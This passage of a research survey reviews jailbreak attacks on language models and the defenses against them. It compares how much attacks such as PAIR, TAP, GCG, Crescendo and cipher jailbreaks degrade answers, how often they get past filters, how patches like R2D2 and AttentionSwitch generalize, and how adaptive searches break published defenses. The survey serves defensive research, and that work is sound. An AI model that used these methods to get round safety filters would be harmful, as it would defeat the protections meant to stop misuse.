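The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely among eight jailbreaks, even when they got past refusals about equally often. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the prompt, reduced accuracy on math problems by up to 92%. Their high success rates may therefore overstate the harm they could do. In the risk formula, the tax lowers $h_f$, the harm per success, without changing $s_f$.

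Newer models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty program and five from expert red-teaming organizations, so this set is closer to what skilled people write than most academic collections. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request with a cipher. The team used five multiple-choice biology and science tests, tried ten ways of asking each question, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

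Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across the tests, and Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, Haiku fell from 64.6% to 39.1% and Opus from 92.4% to 87.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so Haiku lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and Opus lost less than a tenth.

Much of the difference comes from how well a model can read the disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku could not. Jailbreaks that made the prompt longer tended to reduce accuracy more, and accuracy also fell more on tasks that required more reasoning. Even at maximum effort, Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on a test about planning cloning experiments.

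The two studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Zhu and colleagues didn't test PAIR or TAP, the methods with the highest tax in 2025. Their questions were also harmless, and the models would have answered them anyway, so they measured the burden of working through a jailbreak rather than the effect of overcoming a refusal. Their results show that strong models cope well with ciphers and fixed templates, but don't establish whether an attacker model's rewriting still damages the question.

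Search-found attacks are among both the least and the most damaging to answer quality. GCG suffixes barely reduced it on any of the Claude models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a string to put in front of a request so that a filter lets it through, also had little effect, reducing Opus 4.6's answer quality by about 2% at maximum effort. Both methods leave the question unchanged, and the model can apparently ignore the extra text. Answer quality seems to depend more on whether the jailbreak changes the question than on whether a person or a program wrote it.

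Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 biology tasks that required searching, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. Eight of the nine reduced scores by at least 10%, whether or not they used a cipher, and the largest reduction, 76%, came from one that didn't. The figures for cipher jailbreaks are rough because the agents used the cipher only part of the time.

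Many attackers in the Talos logs also gave their assistants long tasks, usually in plain language with a false claim of permission. Such a claim adds little text, so it may degrade a model's answers less than these jailbreaks did, but neither study tested one on its own. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe to release.

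### Getting past a product's filters

Most published success rates were measured on models without added defenses. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models, then retested 16 of the attacks with eight added defenses, mostly filters. The table gives average success rates for some of these attacks. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that checks for jailbreak wording, and Llama Guard 3 is a newer version of the classifier that PAIR used as its judge.

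| Attack | How it works | No added defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Handwritten role-play | 62% | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Zulu | Translation into Zulu | 30% | 4% | 29% | 24% | 4% |
| GCG | Gradient search | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search | 70% | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Random search | Template with an optimized suffix | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
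| PAIR | Model-driven search | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | Model-driven search | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack | Splits the request and swaps in synonyms | 63% | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

Filters changed which attacks worked best. Random search was the strongest attack on the models alone but never succeeded against all eight defenses, while DrAttack and the two model-driven searches kept part of their success. Chu and colleagues attribute this to variety in the prompts. Attacks built from a fixed template or an older jailbreak resemble one another, so a classifier can learn to recognize them, whereas PAIR and TAP write a new prompt each time.

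The perplexity filter had no effect on random search here, although Boreiko and colleagues' version, which checks eight tokens at a time, stopped it completely. The filter here probably averaged over the whole prompt and so missed the strange suffix inside a long, readable template.

Without any jailbreak, the models answered 42% of the 160 questions. They answered most of those on subjects such as political activities and adult content, but only 3% of those about illegal activities. Some of the successes that remained after filtering may therefore be answers to questions the filters were never meant to block.

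In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on seven models with 417 harmful requests, using filters to check both prompts and replies. At least one of the six filters caught nearly every attack. On GPT-4 Turbo, random search got harmful answers to 97% of requests, but Llama Guard flagged every attempt. PAIR succeeded on 56%, and 29% of its attempts got past Llama Guard at both stages. That 29% includes attempts that the model refused, so it is an upper limit on the share that both worked and went undetected. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, only 6% of PAIR's attempts got through.

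Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, did no better. It succeeded on 32% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, but only 4% of its conversations got past Llama Guard and 1% past o3. Gradual escalation can get past a filter that checks one message at a time, but the whole conversation is easy to recognize as an attack.

A filter that catches every attack may also block harmless requests. The team paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a question about the history of bomb technology. o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests and Llama Guard flagged 6%. Prompt Guard flagged all of them, so its nearly perfect detection of attacks in this study means very little. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard missed most of PAIR's and TAP's successful attacks, perhaps because the two teams interpreted its output differently. The o3 filter was accurate but slow, taking about seven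 seconds per conversation compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard, and it cost about one cent per conversation.

These tests show that success rates on bare models overstate what someone could achieve by copying a published attack into a product with good filters. They are weaker evidence about people who adjust their attacks, because neither study re-optimized its attacks against the filters. In both studies, filters completely stopped random search, an attack whose success rate recovered to 82% when Boreiko and colleagues adapted it. AIM's success rate of zero is also weak evidence about new handwritten jailbreaks, because AIM is a famous prompt that developers have had since 2023.

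Zhu and colleagues provide a rare comparison of expert and search-found attacks on a deployed filter. They combined each of their 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests and sent the results through the classifier that protects three of Anthropic's models. The classifier caught most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers from human testers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. A fake government biosecurity drill, written by expert red-teamers, got past it 84% of the time on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search method, got past it 92% to 100% of the time on all three models and lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

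The comparison favors the search because the team ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, while people may have written many of the other jailbreaks against older versions. The comparison also leaves out account monitoring, which might detect the repeated attempts that such a search needs. But the search did find a weakness in a real product that most of the human-written attacks missed.

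## Models trained against known attacks and tested with new ones

When a search finds a weakness, the developer can train the model on the attacks that exposed it and hope that the model will also resist new ones. Researchers check this by training a model on some attacks and testing it with others. In the published experiments, the training helped a lot against some new attacks and hardly at all against others.

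### Training against gradient search

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the source of the HarmBench list of forbidden requests, also describes a defense called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to resist GCG, the search that produces gibberish suffixes. An earlier attempt, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a fixed set of harmful prompts and achieved little. R2D2 keeps searching during training, so the attacks change as the model does.

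GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, which is too slow to start afresh at every step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them a little at a time. At each step it picks eight prompts, runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. If $x$ is an attack prompt, $t$ the agreeing phrase that GCG aims for and $r$ a fixed refusal, each update lowers

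$$-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)\;-\;\log p(r\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{normal}}.$$

The first term is large when the model is likely to agree, and the second is large when it is unlikely to refuse. The third is calculated from ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. All 500 updates took 16 hours on eight processors.

The table compares the result with that of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model without R2D2. The figures are success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests.

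| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Plain request, no jailbreak | about 66% | 14.2% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

GCG's success rate fell by 92% in relative terms, but PAIR's fell by only 18% and TAP's by 9%. Judging by PAIR and TAP, the patch worked much better against the attacks it was built from than against others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may have to include several different kinds of attack.

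The relative drop was much larger for human-written jailbreaks, at 79%, but on average these jailbreaks got about as many answers as plain requests did, from both Zephyr and the R2D2 model. R2D2 seems to have taught the model to refuse harmful requests that it recognized, which ordinary safety training might also have done. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request itself, and the model often failed to refuse the rewritten version. On the 200 requests that were self-contained and didn't involve copyright, it answered 1% when asked plainly, 5% with a human-written jailbreak and 76.5% with TAP.

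GCG's objective may explain part of the gap. R2D2 lowers the probability of the opening phrase that GCG targets, and the team found that GCG could no longer reduce its loss. PAIR can succeed with any opening, so this doesn't affect it. The comparison with Zephyr is also inexact, because Zephyr had an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Training on tactics from real chats

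*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took its attack tactics from prompts people had written in the public chat logs LMSYS and WildChat. The researchers kept about 17,000 prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, choosing only prompts that also got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 look for these and new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found about 105,000 examples, which fell into about 5,700 clusters. The tactics included prefacing the harmful content with a warning, hiding it in humor, and assigning blame in case the model refused.

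The users' prompts combined an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 4.6 for prompts written by PAIR. The users' prompts also formed many more distinct clusters, but that comparison is less informative because it covers nearly 17,000 prompts from users and only 400 from PAIR.

The team made training data by having a language model rewrite harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, then discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or become harmless. It also made harmless lookalikes, written in the style of a jailbreak but asking for nothing forbidden. GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests, so the data resemble real jailbreaks in form but don't reflect the harm people sought. Because the tactics were chosen at random, the data also don't reflect how often people used each one.

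The team then trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus various parts of the new data. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of 250 harmless lookalikes that the model refused.

| Safety data added | New jailbreaks made the same way | DAN prompts | Plain harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
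| Older public data, including DAN prompts | 67.7% | 27.3% | 66.0% | 0.4% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 32.1% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 2.5% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| All harmful data, nothing harmless | 0.2% | 36.7% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The model trained only on harmful data has the best figure in the first column, but it refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes and was much worse at resisting DAN prompts than the model trained on all four kinds of data. Harmless examples therefore improved safety on unfamiliar jailbreaks as well as reducing needless refusals. A likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can do well in training by refusing anything in their style. When half the prompts in that style are harmless,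 it has to base its response on what the user is asking for.

Training on recombined tactics cut the success of DAN prompts from 66% to 14%, but training on the older public data, which contained DAN prompts, barely helped against the recombined tactics. Variety may explain the difference, but so may the quality of the older data. Much of it consisted of answers that raters had preferred to worse ones, which were not necessarily good refusals.

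DAN prompts aren't a completely independent test, either. They were already circulating when many of the logged conversations took place, so some of the tactics in the training data probably came from DAN prompts that users had pasted into the chat.

### Patches built from a few examples

WildTeaming needed tens of thousands of examples to get its best results, but a developer who has just discovered a new jailbreak may have only one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a search could supply the rest. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write similar ones for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each strategy. This search deliberately stays close to a known failure, while most automated searches look for new ones.

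The team used six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo and ciphers. Its best method trained a filter on the variants and on harmless chats, and left the model unchanged. With one observed example per strategy, the filter reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. The team also tried altered versions of each strategy that the filter hadn't seen, such as Morse code when the filter had trained on a letter-shifting cipher and a numerical code. The filter reduced the success of these attacks by 93.6%.

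Adding all the generated variants cut the average attack success rate on both sets of tests from 12% to about 1.3%. A search can therefore help a patch block more attacks even if it discovers no new type of failure. The observed example shows which strategy people are using, and the variants train the filter to recognize that strategy with different wording and a different payload. ChatGPT's safeguard apparently lacked this kind of protection in November 2023, when a few typos were enough to make many blocked jailbreaks work again.

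A simpler patch, a set of text-matching rules that a language model wrote from the same variants, worked nearly as well as the trained filter on familiar attacks but lost more of its effectiveness on altered ones. The trained filter hardly increased refusals of ordinary WildChat messages, but this was a fairly easy test because the filter had been trained on other messages from that dataset.

Peng and colleagues note that the approach depends on noticing a jailbreak before it does much damage. It is better suited to stopping fraud than to stopping someone from building a weapon for which one answer could be enough. They also didn't test whether attackers who knew about the method could get around it.

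*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent patch that changes the model's internal processing but not its weights. It adjusts some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The patch replaces a head's output $o$ at a token with $\alpha o$, where the multiplier $\alpha$ depends on what the head is processing and can strengthen or weaken the output. Training picks a fifth of the heads and learns their multipliers together.

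In the larger of the two main versions, the training set had 60 harmless prompts and 60 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. On OpenChat 3.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model, the share of attacks rejected rose from 43% to 97% across nine attack types. Six of the nine weren't in the training data, but five of those six are gradient methods like GCG, which was. PAIR is the more demanding test, and its success rate fell from 70% to 8%. Training on just one of the three kinds of harmful prompt still gave average rejection rates of 96% to 98% across the attacks.

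Sixty examples are too few to teach a model what is harmful, so the patch probably strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse. That would fit Ball and colleagues' finding that subtracting one jailbreak's effect on a model's activations can stop many others. It wouldn't explain why R2D2 did so little against PAIR, though the two experiments used different models and different PAIR prompts. A patched model that rejects most prompts written for the unpatched model may still fail against a new search.

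The same experiments show that a rejection rate can be misleading on its own. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 120 examples made Llama 3.1 reject 97% of attacks, but the model then gave proper answers to only 10% of harmless prompts. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would score. AttentionSwitch avoided most of this damage, but it raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound harmful from 7.6% to 14%.

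### Human attackers and longer conversations

People can adapt to a defense as they encounter it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers chatted with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, on three of those versions. Each automated attack got only a single message, and the researchers counted a defense as broken on a request if any of the six succeeded.

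On a version protected by circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, the automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of 240 HarmBench requests, while people succeeded on 51.7%. On a version trained with disturbances to its internal activity, the automated attacks succeeded on 10% and people on 75.4%. The third defense was weaker, with the automated attacks succeeding on 68.3% and people on 87.9%. For the fourth, a commercial model called Cygnet, the developers had reported that the automated attacks never succeeded, while people succeeded on 70.4%.

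Two of the defenses also ranked in the opposite order under automated and human attacks. By the published figures for automated attacks, Cygnet was safer than the other circuit-breaker model, but people found it easier to break. The tests used somewhat different settings, so the reversal isn't conclusive, but a developer who relied on automated tests to choose between the two could have picked the one more vulnerable to people.

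This experiment changed two things at once, because people wrote the attacks and could also hold a conversation with the model. Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. Since people broke about 71% of requests on average, they broke only about 6% with a single message, which is in the same range as the success rates of individual automated attacks on the two stronger open defenses. This suggests that their main advantage was conversation. But the red teamers had no reason to fit everything into one message, so they might have broken well over 6% that way if they had tried.

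Later attacks show that programs can write conversations too. ContextualJailbreak's program-written dialogues worked better than the same text sent as one message, and CoFiBreak's trained attacker also wrote conversations. Extra turns don't always help, however. When Xin and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo, Crescendo did worse than PAIR's single messages. These studies used different models from Li and colleagues, so they show what programs can do but not exactly how much each factor contributed to the human advantage.

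The red teamers had other advantages. Up to three people could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and they learned how each defense behaved. For example, the circuit-breaker model produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they gave the forbidden things new names. A trick that reversed the meaning of instructions worked well on two of the other defenses but hardly at all on the version trained with internal disturbances, so they switched to a different approach for that one. The automated attacks ran with their default settings throughout.

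### Attacks re-optimized against the defense

A program that could adapt in this way later did better than the red teamers against circuit breakers, apparently without long conversations. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses with attacks fitted to each one, using reinforcement learning against circuit breakers. The attacking model received a description of the defense, wrote a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each request and trained the attacker on the results. It succeeded on every HarmBench request tested.

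This is the best evidence on why people did better in the earlier experiment. Attacks on this defense didn't need a human author or, it seems, several turns, as long as they could adapt to the defense's responses. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams judged success differently. Also, 32 sessions of five attempts add up to 160 attempts per request, and account monitoring on a commercial product might stop an attacker long before that.

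The other defenses did little better. Two more were models trained to resist prompt injection. One, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but an evolutionary search raised this to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the other, StruQ, in every case, mostly by imitating instructions from the system. Three defenses relied on protective wording in the prompt, and automated attacks beat them at least 95% of the time. Four were filters. Three of these let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The remaining two defenses used a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Against one of them, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with that information.

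More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked only defenses against prompt injection, so the contest didn't test whether people can jailbreak circuit breakers or the other defenses that faced only automated attacks. Participants broke every scenario, even though they didn't know whether a defense was in place. They found 265 successful attacks on one of the protective prompts, 178 on another and 69 on one of the hidden checks. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%.

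In that comparison, the search program missed weaknesses that people found, so a developer who trained a model only on the program's successful attacks would have had no examples for some of these scenarios. The comparison doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, because it set hundreds of people competing for money against one program.

The successful automated attacks were mostly readable because language models wrote them. One presented the attacker's goal as a step that had to come before the user's task, and another set a forbidden request in a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked on models with and without protective prompts. The defenses had stopped particular attacks without removing the weakness behind them.

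Nasr and colleagues argue that training against weak or precomputed attacks fails for the same reason it failed in image recognition. They say that only training that optimizes new attacks during training has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it optimizes. R2D2 fits this pattern, since it ran GCG throughout training and became very hard for GCG to break but stayed vulnerable to attacks that rewrite the request.

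Google's paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the twelve broken defenses as evidence that static protections remain brittle. The results show a limit on what such defenses can achieve against a skilled and persistent attacker, but they don't measure how much harm a patch prevents among people who paste an old jailbreak and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a defense that a new search can break 96% of the time might still stop most of their attempts.

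### When the training carried over

The table gives the attack success rates from the experiments. Where an arrow joins two rates, the first is without the defense and the second is with it; a single rate is with the defense. For AttentionSwitch, an attack counts as successful if the model failed to reject it.

| Defense | Trained on | Result on similar or standard attacks | Result on new attacks |
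|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues | GCG attacks, updated during training | GCG: 69.5% → 5.5% | PAIR: 58.8% → 48.0%; TAP: 66.5% → 60.8% |
| Full data from *WildTeaming at Scale* | Recombined human tactics, plain requests and harmless examples | New jailbreaks made the same way: 71.0% → 1.7% | DAN prompts: 66.0% → 14.0% |
| Jailbreaks alone from the same data | Recombined human tactics | New jailbreaks made the same way: 71.0% → 1.0% | DAN prompts: 66.0% → 44.3% |
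| Filter by Peng and colleagues | One jailbreak per strategy, plus variants | Same strategies: down 99.6% | Altered strategies: down 93.6% |
| AttentionSwitch on OpenChat, by Obidov and colleagues | Plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG | GCG: 65% → 1% | PAIR: 70% → 8% |
| Circuit breakers | Generated attack examples | Six automated attacks combined: 8.3% | People: 51.7%; adaptive program: 100% |
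| MetaSecAlign | Generated prompt injections | Fixed set: 2% | Adaptive search: 96% |

Li and colleagues describe circuit breakers as a defense that isn't tied to any particular attack, while Nasr and colleagues group it with defenses trained on existing attacks. Either way, its results on standard attacks poorly predicted what an attacker who adapted to it could do.

Training protected against new attacks most reliably when they were variations on strategies in the training data. It also worked when the attack surrounded a harmful request with other text but left the request recognizable. It worked much less well for R2D2 when an attacker model rewrote the request. Including harmless lookalike prompts in training helped the model resist unfamiliar jailbreaks. Without them, a patch could appear successful because the model refused too much. The patches that generalized well did so against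 attackers who kept using the same methods. No defense in the table that was tested against attacks re-optimized to beat it held up.

The variety of the training examples seems to have mattered more than whether they came from people or from a search. R2D2 used one kind of search and carried over poorly to PAIR, while WildTeaming, which combined human tactics with machine rewriting, did well on jailbreaks from another source. Peng and colleagues also used both sources, but they chose the target from an observed attack and then used a search to generate similar attacks. AttentionSwitch is the main counterexample, since it did well after training on only one kind of attack.

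None of these experiments tested a patch against the false claims of permission and harmless-looking fragments that were common in records of real misuse. The closest evidence is OpenAI's success with adversarial tests built from its own incidents. In those incidents, a model took actions that nobody had authorized, so the result may not apply to people who deliberately seek help with a crime.

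## Filters tested on unseen sources and later months

A developer can use the attacks it has found to train a filter instead of retraining the model. Published filters often score close to 100%, but most of these scores come from a random split, in which researchers pool all their examples, train the filter on most of them and test it on the rest.

A random split makes the test too easy because the training and test prompts come from the same collections, and many collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. If all the attacks came from a jailbreak forum and all the harmless prompts from an archive of office e-mail, a filter could pass the test just by learning what office e-mail looks like. It would then let through an attack hidden in an e-mail, a realistic form of prompt injection.

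### Holding out a whole source

A filter gives each prompt a score, and researchers often summarize its quality by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{attack}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary questions. The filter was a simple classifier trained on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompts were split at random between training and testing, its AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead tested the filter on each dataset after training it on the other 17, the AUC fell to 0.912. For filters built on three other models, the AUC fell by between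 0.080 and 0.165.

Results varied widely around the average. When trained on all the other sources, the filter caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although both are researchers' lists of forbidden requests. It caught 99% of one set of prompt injections, while the version built on a small Qwen model caught none. A developer therefore can't tell from a good average how a filter will do on a particular new source.

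Fomin also looked for signs that the filter had learned to recognize datasets. A separate classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Fomin then compared the weight $w_j$ that the filter gave to feature $j$ after training on all the data with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If $r_j$ is close to 1, the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if $r_j$ was below 0.5, which means its weight fell by more than half or changed sign when one dataset was left out. By this rule, 28% of the top 50 features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on a larger Gemma model. Other cutoffs give shares from 14% to 56%.

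Removing the 14 shortcuts found on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight or removing the signals that identify a dataset, changed the results on unseen datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Some of those signals also seem to help recognize attacks, which would make them hard to remove safely.

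A filter may also fail on a left-out dataset because that dataset contained the only examples of some kind of attack, which is then new to the filter. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) held out the kind of attack but not the source. Using mostly the 2023 collection by Shen and colleagues, they left out one type of jailbreak at a time, such as role-play or appeals to ethics. The AUC stayed at 0.99 or higher, and the highest miss rate was 8%, on appeals to ethics.

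Filters therefore seem to handle unseen types from a familiar source much better than unseen sources. But the types in this test were all readable jailbreaks from the same period, so they were more alike than Fomin's datasets. A classifier with just over 80% accuracy had also assigned most of the type labels, so some examples of the type meant to be excluded probably stayed in the training data.

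### Newly written prompts

Another problem with public test sets is that a filter's makers may have trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models (language models built as filters) on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57 points. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but had scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

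The two sets also differ in their mix of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that rarely blocks anything would do better on the public set. Qwen3Guard's overall figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones, so the difference in mix doesn't explain its loss. It does account for most or all of the Granite model's loss, since that model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets.

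With only 145 new prompts, each score on them has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is small compared with Qwen3Guard's loss. A more serious limitation is that Young wrote the prompts in styles likely to get past a filter. Many give a professional reason for the request. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the company's vendor database. These prompts resemble the false claims of permission in the Cisco Talos logs more than most public jailbreaks do. Young also says the results can't prove that any model was trained on the public prompts.

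Filters can also wrongly block harmless prompts from a new source. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several detectors of prompt injection. The best scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked prompts that are attacks. But it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts that the researchers had picked from public chat and instruction datasets for being about security, system prompts or similar subjects. It also blocked 48% of 600 harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks.

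Retraining with 419 harmless lookalikes cut the share blocked from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts the researchers had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who had checked the fix only on their own prompts would have thought that the detector had almost stopped blocking harmless requests. A second detector improved a little more on the public prompts, from 46% to 39%, but adding more lookalikes of the same kind didn't help either detector. Shire and Kim didn't test whether harmless examples from the public datasets would have worked better.

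### False alarms when attacks are rare

These rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how many ordinary users a filter would block. But even a low rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and the filter flags a share $r$ of attacks and a share $f$ of harmless prompts, the number of false alarms for each attack it catches is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\, r}.$$

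If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack but has a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms per attack. The table gives the number for other rates, also assuming that the filter catches every attack.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.05% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
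| 1 in 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 5 |

Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their best detector and found that if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% of the prompts the detector blocked would be attacks. A random test set doesn't show this because it usually contains about as many attacks as harmless prompts.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the filter blocks a prompt, but this also lets more attacks through. A threshold set using one group of prompts can also produce more false alarms on another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied a detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated instruction dataset. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged 12% to 27%,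 depending on the model.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 it lowered average detection across twelve families of attack from 97% to 57%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a detector with a 42% catch rate would raise about 240 false alarms for each attack it caught.

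Such failures can occur even when the AUC is high. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of attacks, which combined a fixed template with an optimized suffix, but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. Most of these attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts but below the threshold for blocking, which 5% of harmless prompts exceeded.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to patch the detector by replacing 200 of its reference prompts with examples of the suffix attack and resetting the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of the suffix attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. The trade-off was similar on Vicuna. On Mistral, the patch lowered detection of the suffix attack from 44% to 32% and of the others from 47% to 10%. Training a filter on what one search finds can therefore make it worse at detecting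 other attacks, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

The attacks that reach a filter also change over time. To measure this, Piet and colleagues built a dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, where visitors voted on templates. The votes don't show how often people used each template, so the team simulated use by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws favored templates with the most votes, to represent novices, and the rest favored those gaining votes fastest, to represent people who follow the latest methods. About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

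When a filter was trained on the first month and then left unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. This is direct evidence that even a collection of real jailbreaks becomes less representative with age, although the decline was slow.

The team then retrained the filter every week on new prompts that the previous version had labeled, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this filter caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed filter. Having people label every prompt gave no better result. Self-training worked because new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the current filter to detect most of them. It worked less well when the team started with one week of human labels instead of a month, because early mistakes then carried over into later versions.

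Self-training can't help much with an attack that looks entirely new, because the filter will label it harmless and train on that label. For such attacks, the team built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does. When a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the exploit from the payload. The monitor then combines the exploit with ten other harmful questions and sends them to a small model. The monitor flags a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm.

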